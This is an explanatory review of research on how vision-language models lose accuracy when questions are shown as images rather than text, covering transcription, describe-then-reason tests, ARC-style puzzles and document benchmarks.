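Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower on GSM8K when the questions were shown as an image instead of typed. When the image included a request to work step by step, the model wrote out its working and the gap shrank to 6.6 points, which is similar in size to the losses in this study. Missing working probably explains most of this model's 63-point loss, and something else explains the last few points. The split is approximate because the run with the added request also used different rendering and decoding settings.

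Newer models still lose points on images. *Seeing Isn't Enough* gives these scores for three models from 2026 on MATH-500 and on GPQA Diamond, a selection of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | MATH-500, typed | MATH-500, image | GPQA Diamond, typed | GPQA Diamond, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7 | 94.0 | 76.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 77.8 |

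The models score close to the maximum on MATH-500, which leaves little room for a large difference. On the harder questions, the average loss is 7.5 points. Misread formulas could explain part of this loss, since the comparison has no scores for the models' own transcriptions. The study also capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which is short for graduate-level problems. If the models needed longer responses with images, the cap would have lowered their scores.

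The researchers also developed a training method, TIGER, which uses problems that a model solves as typed text but fails as images. Reinforcement learning on the images raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MATH-500 problems shown as images from 70.9 to 82.4 percent. Training on the same problems as typed text raised it to 79.3 percent, so most of the gain came from practising mathematics and about three points from practising with images. The model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly both before and after the image training, so it did not learn to copy text more accurately.

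### Equal scores with different answers

A change of format can affect more answers than the score difference indicates. Van Sprang and colleagues built the REST benchmark, which presents each question as typed text, as an image, and as a mixture of the two. They left out long questions and questions with formulas in LaTeX code, and asked for step-by-step reasoning every time. In their main analysis, they counted only the questions whose letters and digits the model had transcribed perfectly. They measured how often a model gave the same answer in all three forms, whether right or wrong.

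Among 15 models, this rate ranged from 6.6 percent for the tiny version of DeepSeek-VL2 to 90.7 percent for GPT-5-mini. Part of the benchmark is a set of 150 puzzles with equations such as 2A + B = 15. The puzzles were newly generated, so no model can have seen them in training, and they are very easy to read because they contain only digits, five letters and a few symbols. Mistral Small scored about the same on typed text (60.7 percent) and images (62.0 percent), but its answers to individual puzzles often differed between forms. It gave the same answer in all three forms for only 41.3 percent of the puzzles, and solved 82 percent in at least one form.

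Some of these changes would probably occur without images, because slightly rewording a typed puzzle can also change a model's answer, especially when the puzzle is at the limit of what the model can do. A second typed version with trivial changes would provide a baseline, and only inconsistency above it would be due to the format.

van Sprang and colleagues also asked the models to transcribe the image first and then solve the problem. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score on the equation puzzles by 10.1 points but lowered the score of the small version of DeepSeek-VL2 on MMLU by 13.1. One-pass transcription was just as erratic on GSM8K, where it helped Pixtral-12B and hurt Qwen2.5-VL-32B. When a single response has to contain both the copy and the solution, the copying may disturb the solving. The two-pass version is the better test of reading, despite GPT-5.2's odd result.

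### Why one recovery fits two explanations

Sun and colleagues blame missing reasoning for the modality gap, while *VISTA-Bench* attributes it mainly to limits in perception. Its 1,500 items come from existing benchmarks, and two thirds include a picture. Only the format of the question changes between conditions, from typed text to an image of that text. Among the strongest models in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost 1.6 points overall and GPT-5.2 lost 11.7.

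To test the role of reading, the researchers had separate programs transcribe the pictured questions and gave the results to the models as typed text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored as follows:

| Question given as | Score |
|---|---|
| Original typed text | 59.1 |
| Image | 52.3 |
| Transcription by PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 56.0 |
| Transcription by DeepSeek-OCR | 55.3 |
| Transcription by Tesseract, an older program | 33.2 |

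The best transcription recovered 3.7 of the 6.8 points, possibly because the other program read the text better than Qwen3-VL-8B did. But Qwen3-VL-8B may instead have read everything correctly and reasoned less because the question was an image, in which case replacing the image with text would also raise the score. The 3.1 points that weren't recovered don't show that something besides reading lowers the score, because the program may have garbled formulas or lost the layout. Tesseract's result shows how much a poor transcription can lower scores in a clean-input condition.

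Changing the appearance of the text gives better evidence that perception causes the gap. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 3.1 points overall when questions were shown as images, but 7.7 points when the text was in 9-point type and 9.2 points when it was in a font like brush handwriting. With larger type, the gap nearly disappeared. The wording stayed the same throughout, so the most plausible cause is that some text was harder to read.

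The two studies also disagree about GPT-5.2. Its score fell from 83.2 to 70.2 percent on the 500 items without a picture in *VISTA-Bench*, which test general knowledge, but Sun and colleagues measured a fall from 92.3 to 90.9 percent on the full MMLU benchmark. The choice of questions, the rendering and the reasoning settings could all have contributed to the difference. Qwen3-VL-8B, however, lost about 7.5 points on MMLU in both studies. The modality gap depends on the set-up as well as the model, so a single figure for GPT-5.2 would be misleading.

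### Do fonts matter?

Sun and colleagues found that changing only the font or colours moved scores by up to 38 points. They tried three alternatives, a handwriting font, a monospaced font and light text on a dark background, and only the handwriting font lowered scores on average. Van Sprang and colleagues found almost no effect. For most of their models, image scores with DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a cursive font were within two points of each other.

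Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they measured accuracy and the other team measured consistency. But the other team also reported accuracy for each font, so the choice of measure can't be the reason.

The main analysis in *Same Content, Different Answers*, by van Sprang and colleagues, counts only perfectly transcribed questions, which may remove most of the harm that a hard-to-read font can do. The supplement also gives scores for all questions. On that full set, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82.7 percent with DejaVu Sans and 76.3 percent with Courier New, a difference of 6.4 points. Among perfectly transcribed questions, the difference was 1.1 points. For most of the other models, the font made little difference even when all questions were counted.

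The request for step-by-step reasoning may matter more. Without it, a change of font could lead a model to give a bare answer instead of writing out its working, which could change its GSM8K score by tens of points even if it reads both fonts well. The low error rates in the handwriting transcriptions are consistent with this explanation. Nobody has tested it directly, but an evaluator could repeat the font comparison with and without the request. The two studies also used different handwriting fonts, and one may be harder to read.

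Text colour may affect scores, but the evidence is uncertain. Van Sprang and colleagues report that most models did better with coloured text than with black, especially red and yellow. But each question appeared in only one of six colours, so about 180 questions were red and a different 180 were yellow. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 86.8 percent on red text, 80.5 on blue and 81.9 on black. If the scores for black text cover all the questions, the red questions may have been easier. Testing the effect of colour requires showing the same questions in both black and red.

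### Low resolution, real pages and photographs

Lowering the resolution step by step can show how much of a loss comes from misreading. For the supplement to *Same Content, Different Answers*, the researchers rendered 1,085 MMLU questions at 50, 100 and 200 dots per inch (DPI), after checking that people could still read the text at 50. These are the results at the lowest and highest resolution, in percent:

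| Model | Perfect transcriptions, 50 → 200 DPI | Score on all questions | Score on perfectly transcribed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.4 → 94.3 | 73.4 → 83.8 | 82.1 → 83.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.6 → 97.1 | 83.1 → 87.5 | 84.0 → 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1 → 97.2 | 65.2 → 71.5 | 67.3 → 71.9 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 10.4 points at the lowest resolution, but only 1.5 points on the questions that it transcribed perfectly, so most of its loss looks like a reading problem. For GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, most of the loss remained even on perfectly transcribed questions, so the lower resolution seems to have hurt them in some other way too. The comparison isn't exact, because the questions that a model can still transcribe at 50 DPI are probably shorter and may be easier.

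Many transcription errors do not prevent a correct answer. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 imply that, at 50 DPI, it still correctly answered about 62 percent of the questions it transcribed with a mistake.

Models may also score differently because an image of a real page can differ in content from the typed version. Sun and colleagues found that most models did better with images on scientific papers, but they also tested 100 questions about Wikipedia passages. On these, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 95.0 percent with the typed passage and 85.5 percent with a screenshot of the Wikipedia page and typed instructions. When the researchers turned the original passage into an image instead, it scored 97.5 percent. The screenshots could differ from the stored passages because the articles may have changed and some captures cut off tables or pictures. The 9.5-point loss seems to come from the content or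 layout of the screenshots, not from the use of an image.

Models can lose far more accuracy with a photograph than with a clean drawing. In a smaller experiment in the supplement to *Same Content, Different Answers*, models answered yes-or-no questions about chess positions, such as whether a white bishop could capture a black pawn in one move. GPT-5-mini was right 96.4 percent of the time with a typed list of the pieces and 94.0 percent with a drawn diagram. With a photograph of a real board, it was right 61.5 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The printed text on a photographed exam page may be easier to read than the pieces on a photographed board, but a benchmark that tests only clean, computer-drawn images could still badly underestimate how much accuracy a model loses on a pupil's photograph.

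## How can errors in reading a figure be separated from errors in reasoning?

Misreading figures was the most common error in the Korean study, even with clean input. To find out how often a model would have answered correctly if it had read the figure properly, an evaluator has to supply the figure's content in another form.

One method is to give the model a checked description of the figure as an oracle input, as in the last steps of the ten-page exam protocol. The other is describe-then-reason, in which a model describes the figure and then the same model or a different one answers from that description. The second method is practical for thousands of questions, but the description may be wrong or may contain part of the solution.

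If the describing model is given question 7 about the sea temperature graph, it might include part of the reasoning in its description. Without the question, it may leave out the temperature at 100 metres, because nothing else indicates that this depth is important.

### Puzzles described one image at a time

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used describe-then-reason on puzzles like those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Many researchers treat ARC scores as a measure of reasoning, but Wang and colleagues suspected that models fail mostly because they misread the grids.

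The puzzles came from three datasets. Mini-ARC has smaller grids and simpler rules than ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, one group of line drawings shares a concept that another group lacks, and the model has to decide which group a new drawing belongs to. ACRE shows which objects make a board light up, and the model has to predict whether other objects will light it or answer that there isn't enough evidence to tell.

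In the ordinary condition, the model got all the images of a puzzle at once and answered. In the two-stage condition, it first described each image in a separate request, and then got the images together with its descriptions. It never compared two images while describing, so it couldn't slip the rule that connects them into a description. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

| Puzzles | Model | Images only | Images with the model's own descriptions |
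|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05 | 20.13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 34.5 |

On Mini-ARC the percentages match 12 and 30 solved puzzles out of 149, so GPT-4o still failed about four out of five after describing the puzzles. The ACRE gain is hard to interpret because LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, may only have risen to chance level. Guessing among the three answers would score about 33 percent if each prediction counted separately.

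The researchers then had GPT-4o describe the ACRE images for LLaVA-1.5, whose score rose to 82.5 percent. GPT-4o alone scored 93 percent from the images. The researchers concluded that the two models differ mainly in perception.

### What else the descriptions changed

The two-stage condition changed several things besides perception. Wang and colleagues nonetheless attribute the gains from a model's own descriptions entirely to better perception, because each puzzle's rule stays as hard to infer as before.

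The prompts told the describing model to look for features that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. Much of the reasoning in an abstract puzzle is deciding which features matter. A prompt that names the right kind of feature makes that decision easier, even if every puzzle gets the same prompt. An evaluator could test for this effect by comparing the results with those from a prompt that only asks for a complete description.

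The two-stage condition also gives the model more computation. For a puzzle with three pairs of grids and one test grid, the model writes seven descriptions before it starts on the answer. GPT-4o doesn't generate long reasoning before answering, so the extra writing might help even if it didn't make the grids easier to read. Asking for the same amount of writing in a single request with all the images would be a fairer baseline.

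Models may also reason better about words than about an image they have read correctly. *Seeing Isn't Enough* found this effect in maths problems presented as images: models solved them better from their own transcriptions. The puzzle scores don't rule out the same effect for shapes and colours.

Finally, the images stayed in the prompt, so the scores don't show how well the models would have done from the descriptions alone.

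The ACRE result with GPT-4o's descriptions survives most of these objections. LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions had already given it the extra writing, and they raised its score by 12.5 points. Changing the describing model added another 48 points. The likeliest reason is that GPT-4o's descriptions were more accurate, although they may also have been better organised. It is still not clear how much the reasoning model matters, because the researchers tested only one of the two:

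| | LLaVA-1.5 reasons | GPT-4o reasons |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 describes | 34.5 | not tested |
| GPT-4o describes | 82.5 | not tested |

If GPT-4o had also scored about 35 percent from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, the case that the errors come from perception would be much stronger. A score of 70 percent would mean a good reasoner can make up for a poor description, perhaps by checking the image again.

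### Counting only the first mistake

Wang and colleagues also read through the models' explanations and sorted the wrong answers by hand. They divided each solution into four steps: perceiving the examples, inferring the rule, perceiving the test image and applying the rule. Each wrong answer went to the earliest step that failed. The table combines the two perception steps and the two reasoning steps:

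| Puzzles | Condition | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (50) | Images only | 39 | 5 | 6 |
| | Own descriptions | 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO (100) | Images only | 32 | 6 | 62 |
| | Own descriptions | 13 | 14 | 73 |
| ACRE (50) | Images only | 32 | 6 | 12 |
| | Own descriptions | 25 | 7 | 18 |
| | GPT-4o's descriptions | 0 | 9 | 41 |

With images only, 103 of the 120 wrong answers count as perception errors. Perfect perception would not necessarily have fixed all 103, because if a model misreads a grid and would also have missed the rule, the method counts only the misreading. The method therefore gives a maximum for perception errors and a minimum for reasoning errors.

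In the table, some of these hidden errors appear when the models use their own descriptions. Perception errors fell by 41, from 103 to 62, but wrong answers fell by only 24 because reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34. The puzzles were the same, so most of the additional reasoning errors had probably been there already, hidden by misread images. By contrast, when LLaVA-1.5 used GPT-4o's descriptions on ACRE, 25 perception errors disappeared and only two reasoning errors replaced them, so poor perception had kept it from most of the right answers.

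A wrong answer can also be given more than one label, as in *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 102 tasks in which a model learns something from images or video, such as the rules of an altered board game, and applies it to a new case. On tasks where GPT-5.4 with extended thinking had to discover a pattern from examples, 60 percent of the failed responses got a reasoning label and 33 percent got a label for misread visual evidence. These are the tasks most like ARC puzzles, and perception errors don't dominate in them. This doesn't contradict the earlier percentages, because the model and the tasks are different.

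### ARC as digits and as pictures

Misreading images can't explain most published ARC scores, because most models were not given images. According to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), nearly all evaluations, including the official ones, present the grids as rows of digits, each standing for a colour.

Beger and colleagues compared digits with images on ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles built around concepts such as "inside and outside". Models had to state the rule in words as well as produce the final grid, and people judged whether the rule captured the intended concept. These are the percentages of correct grids, with medium reasoning effort:

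| Solver | Digits | Images | Digits, with Python | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| People | – | 73.0 | – | – |

With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent of the puzzles but got only 29.2 percent of the grids right. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 23.5 and 5.8 percent. Both models therefore stated the intended rule for a good number of puzzles that they failed. They often got the grid size wrong, and one wrong cell is enough to fail a puzzle. Checking the stated rule is a useful second measurement that needs no extra input condition, but it doesn't show whether the model then misread the test grid, misapplied the rule or made a mistake writing out the cells.

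Digits caused the opposite problem. In the version with Python, about 27 percent of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7 percent for people. In one puzzle, which asks the solver to remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size and then by the digit representing their colour. Translating the grids into digits had given the colours an order that nobody could see in the picture.

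Newer models also fail such puzzles when there is no image to misread. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, gave open-weight models 1,600 new puzzles written as digits, with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 percent of the grids right, but each model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. Some of these failures may still resemble perception errors, since a model has to recognise a square in rows of digits before it can reason about squares.

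Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro play one level of a game from ARC-AGI-3, a newer version of the benchmark that consists of small games without instructions. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when given digits, but needed only 12 to 24 when given an image. Banwait ran each format only once, but the difference is large.

Banwait also tested the model on a harder level, where it used up all its actions without finishing. When he gave it an "oracle briefing", it completed the level in six actions. He concludes that the model could already plan and had only failed to perceive the level correctly. But the briefing also explained what each object does and how the game works, which is most of what a player has to discover, so the model may have perceived everything correctly and not worked out the rules.

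The gap between people and models that Wang and colleagues tried to explain has also since shrunk. Reasoning models now exceed human performance on the original ARC. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports average human scores of 76 percent on that benchmark and 60 percent on its successor, ARC-AGI-2. On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, Banwait lists scores of about 99.9 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 100 for an NVIDIA system built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. His own system scored 16.5 on hidden games, but it had to run an open model on one graphics card without internet access, so its score is weak evidence about the strongest models.

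### The same puzzle as a table, an image or both

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?*, avoided having to translate pictures into text by choosing puzzles already made of characters. Their benchmark, CrossMath, has 250 crosswords made of equations, in which the model fills in the missing numbers. Each puzzle comes as an image, as a typed table and as both together, and people checked that the versions contain the same information.

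Qwen3.5-Plus solved 92.8 percent of the puzzles from the table, 12.4 percent from the image, and 74.8 percent when given both. Adding the image to the table lowered the score by 18 points, even though the image contained no information that the table lacked. The description-only step of the exam protocol is meant to detect this kind of distraction.

Xu and colleagues argue that perception is not the main reason for the low image scores. Their best evidence is that models made few errors when they only had to copy an image into a table. But a model may read more carefully when copying is its only task, and if the error rate covers only the characters, it excludes numbers placed in the wrong cell. Removing the borders between cells hurt performance more than changing fonts, colours or backgrounds, which suggests that finding the right cells was part of the difficulty. A more direct test would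 have each model copy the image into a table, then solve the puzzle from that table in a second pass.

Their other arguments are weaker. Misreading alone would make accuracy fall as a number takes more steps to work out, because longer chains depend on more numbers from the image. They report this decline but say that misreading would affect all numbers equally. If a model reads each number correctly 90 percent of the time and never miscalculates, it will get a one-step answer that depends on two numbers right 0.9² = 81 percent of the time, and a four-step answer that depends on five numbers right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent of the time.

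They also argue that training would not have helped if the model couldn't read the images. After training on images of 5,000 other puzzles, Qwen3.5-9B's image score rose from 3.2 to 50.4 percent. Its score on typed tables also rose, from 44.0 to 76.4 percent, so it had learned something about solving these puzzles. It may also have learned to read the images better, since the gap between the formats narrowed from 41 points to 26.

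### Descriptions for 2026 models

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) comes closest to repeating Wang and colleagues' test on current models. It is a benchmark of 1,391 puzzles like those in IQ tests. For 209 of them, which use images of everyday objects, people checked and corrected a description that covers everything relevant without hinting at the rule or the answer. Each model described the puzzle as if to someone who couldn't see it, then tried to solve it in the same response. GPT-5.2 judged the model's description against the checked one.

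Of the five models tested, the strongest, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, still got about 9 to 12 percent of the puzzles wrong when their description was correct. Even at this low rate, such errors can be a large share of a model's total. In a hypothetical example, a model describes 80 of 100 puzzles correctly and solves 72 of those, plus 8 of the other 20. Of its 20 errors, 8 (40 percent) follow a correct description.

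The 9 to 12 percent may overstate or understate the rate of reasoning errors. GPT-5.2's judgments differed from those of human judges on 6 percent of Claude Opus 5's descriptions and 8 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, so some of these errors may follow a misreading that GPT-5.2 failed to detect. On the other hand, puzzles that are easy to describe may also be easy to solve, in which case the models would make more reasoning errors on the rest. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also gave the models the checked descriptions alongside the images, accuracy improved but errors remained.

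Chen and colleagues went further by using oracle inputs. They tested GPT-5.4 with extended thinking on 24 of their 102 tasks under five conditions. A task counted as solved only if the response met every criterion.

| Teaching material | New case | Tasks solved | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Images | 9 (37.5%) | 79.3% |
| None | Images | 0 (0%) | 41.4% |
| Images | Images and text | 15 (62.5%) | 85.0% |
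| Images and text | Images and text | 18 (75%) | 89.3% |
| Text | Text | 18 (75%) | 87.1% |

The condition without teaching material worked as a blind control because the model solved no tasks in it. Describing the new case in text led to a net gain of six solved tasks, and describing the teaching material as well added three more. Six tasks remained unsolved even when presented entirely as text. Chen and colleagues found that many of the remaining failures involved long chains of updates, such as repeatedly choosing an element, excluding it and moving on.

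The scoring rule makes reading errors look more important than they would with partial credit. Describing the new case raised the share of solved tasks by 25 points but the share of criteria met by less than 6. One misread coordinate can make an otherwise correct response fail, and correcting it then changes the whole task from failed to solved.

Chen and colleagues' text versions presented what mattered more clearly than the original material, so some of the gain may come from good editing. The rise from 62.5 to 75 percent is also a difference of only three tasks out of 24.

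A smaller test with assembly manuals separates finding the right place in the manual from reading it. Telling the model which page to look at raised the share of criteria met from 59.0 to 70.5 percent, but the model still solved no task completely. Cropping the relevant part raised the share only to 63.8 percent, though the model did solve one task completely. The crop may have removed surrounding steps that the model needed to work out how far the assembly had progressed.

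### One reasoner, six sources of evidence

An evaluator can also keep the reasoning model fixed and change how it learns about the image. *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?* calls this the Vision-Stripping Test. The reasoner, Qwen3-8B, only ever gets text. Software or a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, supplies the evidence. These are the scores on three of the six benchmarks, which cover college-level questions shown as images, text in images, and charts:

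| What the reasoner gets besides the question | MMMU-Pro, pictured | OCR-BenchV2 | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Plain OCR text | 21.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| OCR with layout, tables and formulas | 31.0 | 35.0 | 15.0 |
| Description written without the question | 34.0 | 34.5 | 21.0 |
| Description written with the question | 29.0 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| Several rounds of tools and descriptions | 45.0 | 52.5 | 33.0 |

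Plain OCR was useless on all three. A chart's labels and numbers mean little without their positions, so recognising characters is only a small part of reading a figure. Showing the question to the model that described the images helped on charts and on text in images, probably by directing its attention to the right detail, but it did not help on the college-level questions.

The study also reports how many questions each source was the first to solve, going down the list. On ChartQA, 59 percent of the questions were not solved by any source. These failures can't be divided into reading errors and reasoning errors, because a three-billion-parameter model wrote the descriptions and nobody checked them for accuracy. The study suggests that the unsolved questions on MMMU, an older set of college-level questions, mostly need better reasoning, but testing that would also require correct descriptions.

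These shares depend on the order of the list, and every additional source gives the reasoner another chance to guess right. On MMMU, at least one source led to a correct answer for 70.4 percent of the questions, although the best single source scored 63.0. The MMMU scores are also not fully comparable, because their margins of error correspond to about 500 questions when the reasoner had no image evidence but only 100 when it had several rounds of tools.

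### Which figures can be put into words?

All these methods need figures that can be converted to text without losing content. CrossMath puzzles meet this requirement because they consist of numbers and symbols in fixed positions. Tables, board positions and bar charts with printed values are similar. Question 7's graph is a borderline case. A list of temperatures every ten metres is enough for that question, but listing only the two values at 100 metres would also reveal which depth is relevant.

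Other figures lose essential information when described in text. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues left out all puzzles about rotated shapes and three-dimensional objects, because a description would have dropped spatial detail or given away the rotation. Chen and colleagues used mainly artificial tasks for their text conditions and left out long manuals. *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?* lists medical images, fine distinctions between similar objects, and exact curves and shapes as material that text may not capture. Oracle experiments therefore tend to leave out the figures that are hardest to read, and perception may matter more for those figures than the results suggest.

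Describing a figure in words can change the task even when the words capture all the facts. In question 3 of the Korean exam, the solver has to check on a diagram whether rising rock crosses its melting curve. A description stating that the lines cross gives away the answer, while one that lists points on both lines makes the model calculate a crossing that a student would simply see. Neither description separates reading the diagram from reasoning about it, because in this question they are largely the same step.

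An evaluator can test a description by having someone who hasn't seen the figure redraw it from the text. If the new drawing supports the right answers to several questions about the original, the description leaves out little of importance. If a figure fails this check, the evaluator can keep the image and make it easier to read. In question 7, for example, the evaluator could write "August" and "February" directly on the curves. If the model then stops swapping the months, it was having trouble matching the line styles to the legend, and the rest of the graph can stay as it was.

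## When does a clean input make the test easier, harder or different?

Typing out a question can change its content. The transcription can leave out something the candidate needs, which makes the test harder, or do part of the candidate's work, which makes it easier. It can also contain errors. Evaluators often treat a model's score on typed text as its real ability and attribute any drop from it to the difficulty of reading an image, which assumes that the transcription left the content unchanged.

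### Papers that models understood better as images

Sun and colleagues found the usual modality gap reversed on QASPER, an existing set of questions about scientific papers. Every model they tested on it scored higher with images of a paper's pages than with the typed text. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 77.3 percent with the images and 51.9 percent with the text.

The typed version may have lost something that the pages show. The researchers had removed all questions that depend on tables or figures and left the reference list out of both versions, but the images still contained the layout. A further condition helps to test this explanation. In it, the models got what appears to be the same stored text, drawn as a plain image. These are the scores with typed instructions in both image conditions:

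| Model | Typed text | Text drawn as an image | Images of real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9 | 70.5 | 75.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 44.0 | 62.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.7 | 70.1 | 76.4 |

The drawn text contains no more information than the typed text, yet it accounts for 73 to 84 percent of the gain. Lost layout can therefore explain at most about a quarter of the reversal. Sun and colleagues suggest that models benefit from training on many real documents, but that doesn't explain the gain from drawn text either.

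The problem may lie in the typed condition. In the published example, the question comes before the entire paper, with only a formatting instruction after the paper. The result also depends on the scoring method. The percentages come from GPT-5, which judged each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong. When the researchers instead measured word overlap with the reference answer, GPT-5.2's score rose only from 25.6 with typed text to 29.6 with pages, and InternVL3-8B did slightly better with typed text. An evaluator could repeat the question after the paper, check that the paper wasn't cut short, and read a sample of the answers. Without such checks, the QASPER result is weak evidence that transcription loses information.

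### What a transcription loses

*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) gives better evidence. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B 847 questions from MMLongBench-Doc and supplied only the pages that contain the evidence, so the model didn't have to search for them. It got these pages as text from the transcription program PaddleOCR-VL, as images, or as both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the kind of evidence a question depends on:

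| Evidence | Transcription | Page images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running text | 47.8 | 44.3 | 55.3 |
| Tables | 48.4 | 37.8 | 48.4 |
| Page layout | 37.3 | 44.1 | 50.8 |
| Charts | 19.1 | 43.3 | 45.5 |
| Figures | 23.8 | 40.3 | 44.8 |
| All questions | 38.8 | 45.6 | 52.5 |

Compared with images, the transcription made table questions about 11 points easier and chart questions 24 points harder. In one case, the relevant page consisted of a single chart, and the program output only an image placeholder. The model declined to answer from the placeholder but read the correct value from the page image. Including the figures as separate images in the clean input avoids this loss if the evaluator extracts all of them.

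The smaller differences depend on the settings. The results in the table are for images of at most about 500,000 pixels per page. With a limit of about 750,000, the model scored 51.5 percent on running text from images alone, more than it scored from the transcription. An evaluator could therefore find that transcription either helps or hurts on such questions, depending only on image size.

The score also depends on the transcription program. On PDFs that already contain typed characters, it ranged from 26.6 to 42.3 percent, depending on whether the text came from one of three transcription programs or from the PDF itself. When the model also got the page images, the spread fell from 15.7 points to 4.2, probably because the model could read in the images what a bad transcription had damaged.

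A transcription can mislead a model even if no word is missing. In one test item, the model had to count the market names a document lists under Los Angeles. There are 13, numbered 14 to 26. All three transcription programs kept every name, but two ran the rows together, and with those transcriptions the model answered 26. It answered correctly with the third, which kept the rows apart, and with one of the faulty ones when it also had the page image.

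The categories in the table are only a rough guide to what a question needs. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, Zhang (2026) had a model label the questions that require the page image. By these unverified labels, the PDF's own text is enough for 231 of the questions marked as chart or figure questions, about half of them, mostly because the value is printed on the chart. Another 75 questions need the image although they are marked as neither. Even when given this kind of text, Qwen3-VL-8B answered only about a quarter of the chart questions, and a printed value is of little use if the model can't tell which bar it belongs to.

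Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues (2026), in *DISCO*, compared page images with two kinds of transcription, one by an OCR program and one by a vision-language model. They counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer:

| Documents | OCR text | Model's transcription | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms and letters | 87.6 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| Infographics | 75.4 | 71.1 | 78.5 |
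| Multi-page documents | 56.2 | 55.5 | 49.8 |

Images did best on infographics, where position and colour carry meaning, and text did best on multi-page documents. The result for forms is less certain, because switching from one OCR program to another changed the score by 3.3 points, about as much as the difference between OCR text and images. The scoring rule also favours long responses, because a response that lists several possible answers may contain the right one.

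A model's transcription accuracy also depends on its instructions. When Benkirane and colleagues added advice about handwriting to the prompt, the share of wrong characters fell from 17.5 to 8.0 percent for GPT-5-mini but rose from 16.3 to 20.1 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In *Not Search, but Scan*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models complete scientific papers and asked them to find an error without hints about what to look for. Nine models, most of them from 2025, got the papers both as page images and as text from Tesseract, the older program that garbled many questions in *VISTA-Bench*. They scored 4.8 points higher on average with text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two models account for most of this difference. Grok 4 rose from 4.0 to 20.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 15.6 to 30.3, while the other seven gained 1.7 points on average.

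Li and colleagues report that models did better with images on errors in calculations and formulas, because Tesseract lost much of that content. GPT-5 did, scoring 13.8 with images and 4.7 with text, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.6 with images and 10.3 with text. The averages for the nine models are almost equal, at 4.9 with images and 5.1 with text. Text therefore loses its advantage for this kind of error, but images aren't clearly better either.

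### What a transcriber adds

Anyone who types out an exam page has to decide, for example, whether a smudge is a minus sign and which of two adjacent graphs belongs to a question. These decisions may all be correct, but a model given the page image has to make them itself.

Zhang's revision of MMLongBench-Doc reworded a question about a company's total debt. The company's financial report listed short-term borrowings, long-term debt and lease liabilities separately, so several totals were defensible. The new wording names the lines to add up. This improves the benchmark as long as the model gets the new wording in every condition. If only the typed version had it, the gain from a clearer question would look like a gain from typed text.

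Descriptions of figures carry the greatest risk. Suppose a geography question shows a map with four walking routes and asks which one is steepest. Contour lines on the map mark every 20 metres of height. Route C crosses nine lines in 1 kilometre, route D crosses ten lines in 2.5 kilometres, and the other two routes are gentler. An evaluator could describe the map in several ways:

- "The contour lines are closest together along route C." This gives away the answer. Even a candidate who doesn't know what contour lines are would choose C, because it is the only route mentioned.
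- A list of each route's length and the number of lines it crosses. This doesn't name the answer, but it does the counting and reveals which two quantities matter. The candidate only has to work out that C climbs 180 metres per kilometre and D climbs 80.
- A table of the height at every 50 metres along each route. This gives the fewest hints, but it replaces map reading with arithmetic.

The sentence about route C makes the question easier than the original. The table of heights makes it a different question, which a model could do well on without being able to read a map. The list falls somewhere in between. If a model fails with the map and succeeds with any of these descriptions, the evaluator still has to determine which steps of the task the description removed.

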